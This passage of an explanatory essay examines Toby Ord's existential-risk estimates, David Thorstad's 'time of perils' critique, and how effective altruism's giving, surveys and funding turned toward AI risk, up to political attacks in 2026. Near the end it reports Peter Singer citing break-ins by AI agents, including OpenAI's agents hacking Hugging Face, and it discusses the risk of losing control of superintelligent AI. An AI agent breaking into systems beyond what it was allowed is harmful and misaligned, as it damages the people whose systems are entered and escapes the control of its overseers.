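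Thorstad then tries to defend the larger claim by assuming that each century is worth more than the one before. At Ord's level of risk, steady growth raises the gain from a tenth of a century's value to only six-tenths, while growth with the square of time raises it to 6.6 times the value of our century. He also considers cutting the risk by a tenth in every century instead of only this one, which gains two-thirds of a century's value.

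Assuming a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, does make a large difference. On this view, risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table applies Thorstad's formula to Ord's risk estimate of one in six and shows how many centuries' worth of value we gain, on average, by cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the time of perils | Gain if later risk is 1 in 100 per century | Gain if later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century |
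|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.4 | 139 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 80 |
| 20 centuries | 0.15 | 5.3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Ord's case for putting the far future first therefore depends on the dangerous period being short and the period after it being extremely safe. One in 10,000 is his estimate of natural risk alone, so the right-hand column applies only if humanity has almost eliminated the risks it creates for itself.

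The objection doesn't affect his arguments from duty to past generations and from virtue, because they don't depend on how many centuries lie ahead. But those arguments didn't imply astronomical value either.

### Will the risk fall?

Ord had given an answer before Thorstad's paper came out. In a 2021 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?*, he called one in six "an unsustainable level of risk". At that risk per century, humanity would last about six centuries on average. Even at 1% per century, it would last only about 100 centuries, far fewer than it has already survived. So the risk has to fall and keep falling if humanity is to have a long future.

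This argument shows only that if humanity lasts a long time, the risk will have come down, which is less than Ord needs. It gives no reason to expect either, because it is equally consistent with a civilisation that never controls its risks and dies out early.

To show that the risk is likely to fall, Ord has to explain how it would. Following Sagan, he blames the danger on power growing faster than wisdom, and he hopes that humanity will mature and become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this "thin on details". He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. But cutting the risk from one in six to one in 10,000 means reducing it by a factor of nearly 1,700.

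Thorstad also considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects societies to spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad calls the argument one of the best available, but doubts that it works when new technology causes the danger, because safety technology can be dangerous too. Ord himself worries that a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

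Ord can make a better reply by appealing to AI than to wisdom, though Thorstad sets the AI argument aside as too complicated for one paper. Ord's 20% is the chance of losing control when people first create something more intelligent than themselves. This transition happens once, so it makes little sense to count its risk again every century. If it goes well, most of Ord's one-in-six risk disappears, but about one in 15 remains, mostly from other technologies, which is still much too high for a long future. A well-behaved superintelligence might reduce that risk too, but the argument would then depend on what such a system would do, which is even harder to predict than whether people will build one.

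Ord's argument may still succeed if there is only a modest chance that the risk will fall, because the gain would be so large. Readers debated how large that chance is when Thorstad posted a version of his paper on the EA Forum as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One commenter doubted that risks of one in four ever persist for long, and said that even death-row prisoners and kamikaze pilots don't face them repeatedly. Another replied that technology might suddenly raise the risk and keep it at the higher level. The first commenter then conceded that general considerations of this kind might make someone between 90% and 99.9% confident that no short time of perils is coming.

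The value of reducing risk depends heavily on where in that range someone's estimate falls. The most favourable entry in the table is a gain of 139 centuries. If there is a 10% chance that the world is like that, and otherwise the risk never falls, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 14 centuries on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the average gain is about a quarter of a century, not much better than in the simple model. Ord's priorities look right to someone near the top of the range, provided they are willing to act on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Thorstad has shown that longtermists need to justify the chance they assign to that benefit, and that high estimates of present risk don't justify it.

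### Revisions since 2020

Ord reassessed four of the risks from *The Precipice* in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario and scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it.

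He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next outbreak. He also said that research to make viruses more dangerous had been one of his greatest concerns in the book, although in 2020 he told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't think much of the risk came from such research.

The picture for AI was also mixed. The book had focused on systems that pursue goals in the world, like the game-playing programs of the time, and language models didn't naturally work that way. They had also been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, so the problem was now to make them care about those values. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. Some of Ord's reassurance dated quickly. He had suggested that language models might level off near human ability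 because they learn from human writing, but by July 2026 he was discussing an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, which he found impressive.

Ord gave no new numbers in 2024, saying that none had changed much, but his later forecasts make his AI risk estimate hard to keep unchanged. In March 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from three years to 100 years, which implies about a 90% chance within a century. In 2020 he had put the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity at 50%. If he still saw a 20% chance of losing control, the risk from AI would now be about 18%, higher than his original estimate of total existential risk. He can keep his AI estimate at one in ten only if he has become considerably more hopeful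 about control.

Much of Ord's writing in 2025 and 2026 is about how fast AI is improving and what it costs. In December 2025 he used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, to estimate what an AI agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which it failed half the time, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He suspected that the price data for OpenAI's models were too high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of his wider argument about the expense of running AI, but points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In February 2026 he dropped his earlier suggestion that an agent is equally likely to fail at every stage of a task, after another researcher's analysis showed that the risk of failure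 declines as the task goes on. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving themselves probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause because a pause ends by default, whereas ending a moratorium would require society to decide that there was a good case for starting again.

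## How did effective altruism turn toward existential risk and AI?

Giving What We Can changed its pledge twice in 2014, and the changes show how and when its aims widened. jefftk traced the changes in what members' gifts were meant to do.

| Period | Purpose of the gifts |
|---|---|
| 2011 to early 2014 | "fight poverty in developing countries" |
| First half of 2014 to about the end of the year | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" |
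| Since about the end of 2014 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" |

The words "now and in the years to come" extended the pledge to future people. In jefftk's reading, members could now give to reduce existential risk if the gift seemed worthwhile even counting only the benefits to people in developing countries. Extinction would kill them too, so anyone who thought the risk was high could easily meet that condition. He looked for a public discussion of the change but couldn't find one.

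Dropping "developing countries" caused a long argument. Michelle Hutchinson proposed the change to members and supporters on behalf of Giving What We Can. Singer and MacAskill were each about to publish a book on effective altruism, and she worried that as the movement grew, its name would stop meaning much. She thought giving 10% could be standard among effective altruists, but only if those who favoured animal charities could pledge it too. A separate pledge for other causes, she thought, would split the movement and push out any member who came to think that fighting factory farming did more good than fighting poverty.

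Hutchinson didn't expect the change to matter much to people concerned with the far future, because she thought the pledge already covered them. She said some members already believed that preventing catastrophes was the best way to help humanity, including the poor. So the public argument was mostly about animals and what the society stood for, and the pledge had opened to existential risk months earlier.

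Gregory Lewis opposed the change. He wrote that almost all morally serious people agree that it is good to give a lot to the very poor, while the movement's other causes have much less support from common sense. That agreement earned the society trust and drew in people who accepted only some of the movement's ideas. Lewis thought these people helped keep the movement from becoming insular and arrogant. He feared that the poverty mission would gradually lose its substance, or survive as a façade kept up by insiders who assumed that something else mattered more.

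Hutchinson replied that the society cared deeply about poverty and would go on evaluating only poverty charities. In her view, admitting that other causes might do even more good didn't weaken that message, and members who gave elsewhere still thought poverty was hugely important. The staff and trustees, who probably included Ord, all leaned towards the change, and the society adopted it.

Her promise about evaluations didn't last. Giving What We Can now relies on two funds that include work on catastrophic risks, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo by one of its managers (Moore, 2026). But Lewis's fear was about what insiders really thought, and the choice of funds doesn't show that.

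### What effective altruists favour

An early survey shows that concern about the future was already widespread. Two groups within the movement, .impact and Charity Science, collected answers for *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* in May 2014 and analysed those of 813 people who considered themselves members. Respondents could back several causes, and a reader discussing the survey pointed out that 579 had backed fighting poverty, while 441 had backed at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future.

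The sample may not have been typical. Of those respondents, 255 had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong and 82 through Giving What We Can. LessWrong may have brought in three times as many members, or its readers may have been more likely to see the survey.

Global health and poverty was clearly the leading cause among effective altruists in 2015, but AI risk had caught up by 2024. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses and found that 35% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, while 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals.

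In their answers, people who were more involved in the movement allocated 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less involved people allocated 30% and 46%, respectively. So someone who mainly meets the movement's staff and organisers will think the turn toward longtermism is stronger than it is across the whole membership.

Some of the change came from people who switched causes. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, each roughly a quarter of all respondents. But the surveys can't show how much of the turn came from changed minds, because they miss people who left. If members who cared only about poverty left, the share of respondents favouring AI would rise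 even if nobody changed their mind.

### Where the money went

The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By Moore's estimate, it directed about $1 billion in 2025. About half went to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes existential risks, about 35% to global health and about 10% to animals.

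Moore also estimated the total for more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money in this way. It grew from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, and the share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%. These figures imply that funding for catastrophic risks rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million. Coefficient Giving supplied about $500 million of that $600 million, and everyone else's contribution stayed near $100 million. Meanwhile, GiveWell roughly doubled the money it directed, to about $490 million, all for global health.

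The shares are rounded, so the dollar amounts are approximate, but they suggest that Coefficient Giving was responsible for nearly all the growth in spending on catastrophic risks that year. Without it, the share going to these risks would have fallen from about 20% to 10%. Smaller funders can be even more concentrated on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

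Whether this took money from poverty work depends on the years compared. Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommended programmes for 2021, up from $100 million the year before, and tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Those plans fell through, partly because FTX collapsed (*EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*). In December 2025 the funder promised GiveWell only $175 million for 2026.

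That decline is easy to overinterpret. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reported that AI was displacing global health, but its author withdrew some of the conclusions after readers pointed out missing data, including perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. One reader calculated from the post's inflation-adjusted figures that grants for global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, and grants for longtermist causes fell by 13%.

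In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, calling this a "one-off surge" made because it expected much more philanthropic money for such work in future. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast that its grants for the year would approach or exceed $1 billion. So funding for global health fell for a while and then grew rapidly, though global health did stop being the main focus of the movement's largest funder.

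These figures don't show where pledge donations go, because Moore doesn't separate them from other gifts. Excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about 40% of the money went to global health, 20% to catastrophic risks, 20% to climate change and 10% to animals. But more than a third of that money came through Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs, so the split may differ greatly from how people who donate a tenth of their salary give.

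The change is easier to see at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well because it thought AGI might come by 2030. It had ranked AI among the most important problems for years, and it kept its older material on other causes online. The decision reflects the views of the charity's leaders and affects what newcomers hear first, but it isn't a measure of what most effective altruists believe.

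### Why it happened

Ord's book *The Precipice* can't have started the turn, because it came out in 2020 and support for work on AI had been rising in the surveys since 2015. His earlier influence is harder to rule out, given his long connection with Bostrom's institute. But other people were also pushing the movement in that direction, and most of them didn't need Ord to persuade them.

Bostrom's arguments predated Ord's, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI. The LessWrong circle had started with AI rather than poverty.

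Large funders made it possible to work on these risks full time. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, and Holden Karnofsky co-founded both. Like Ord, he moved from global poverty to AI, but he had far more money to direct. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

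AI itself then improved, and survey respondents' ratings of AI risk rose between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, their agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. If arguments like Ord's had been driving the increase in concern about AI, that agreement should have risen too. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause.

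A reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect it to be dangerous within ten years. One of the researchers replied that people who rated AI highly wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice as large a share as others did. So longtermism and concern about AI are still correlated, even if longtermism doesn't explain the recent growth.

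Effective altruism would probably have turned toward existential risk and AI without Ord. But he made the change easier to follow for people who had joined to fight poverty, because he started from a premise about distant strangers that they had already accepted.

### Recruitment and self-funding

Some critics see this as a bait and switch, in which the movement draws people in with malaria nets and then moves them on to AI. There is evidence for the pattern. The most involved members care less about poverty than other members do, many have switched causes, and in 2014 Lewis described Giving What We Can as a common route into the wider movement.

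The evidence for a deliberate plan is much weaker. Hutchinson publicly asked for objections before the main change to the pledge, and proposed letting existing members choose whether to adopt the new wording. People may also change their minds because they find an argument convincing, as Ord did. This doesn't excuse an organisation that advertises malaria nets to people it hopes will work on AI, but the surveys alone can't prove that the shift was planned.

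In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that effective altruism now mostly supports an insular group of people around the technology industry. He counts nearly $490 million in Coefficient Giving grants for long-term and existential risks in 2025, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. He says much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for effective altruists themselves.

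Davis also applies the movement's own test, that a problem should be important, neglected and tractable. He thinks AI safety isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and isn't neglected, because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. He adds that some safety research has made AI systems more capable, which most effective altruists consider dangerous.

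His figure for global health is probably too low or uses a narrower category. Moore's estimate implies about $350 million, and Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million combined. The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 also goes overwhelmingly to people outside the movement. Anthropic's value is a poor measure of neglect, since investors are paying for its products and not for safety research alone. Paying researchers isn't in itself evidence of self-dealing, since any research grant does that, including one for malaria.

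Davis is right that outsiders have few ways to check these grants. GiveWell could find the error in the deworming estimate because there was a spreadsheet and a known number of children with worms, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a fellowship prevented. Moore notes that Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risks. This lack of outside checks is a serious weakness when funders and recipients belong to the same small community.

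Émile Torres, a philosopher who defended the movement until about 2019, expects the problem to grow. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres doesn't trust the movement's leaders with the money, citing their promotion of Bankman-Fried and the $18.5 million that Effective Ventures, the movement's umbrella charity, spent on an Oxfordshire mansion. The buyers had defended the mansion as a conference venue they could later resell.

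Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, cites an estimate that up to $156 billion could go from Anthropic to philanthropy. Moore is more cautious, because nobody knows when the money will arrive or whether the donors will follow the movement's principles. Moore also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's pledge as a student. This directly links Ord's society to the head of a leading AI company, though it doesn't show that the pledge led Amodei to work on AI.

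### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The posts were part of a wider pro-AI campaign, which Gold (2026) described that month in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

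A memo then circulated in the White House accusing effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work in the White House. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement. Amodei has denied being a member, and Ord, MacAskill and Karnofsky have far better claims to have built it. But Amodei does have ties to the movement, including through his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who is married to Karnofsky.

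Critics on the left also attacked the movement, but for being close to the technology industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought its excesses were far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complained of.

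Singer (2026) answered the administration in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He wrote that donors using evaluators such as GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration had cut foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists had been right to warn that AI systems might not do what people wanted. As evidence, he cited recent break-ins by AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

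The break-ins support that warning, though they don't show how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Singer said he wasn't an "AI doomer". Most Americans don't seem to share Trump's view that the danger is a hoax. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Even so, Singer opened his defence with the lives saved by fighting poverty, the work Lewis had said nearly everyone could support.
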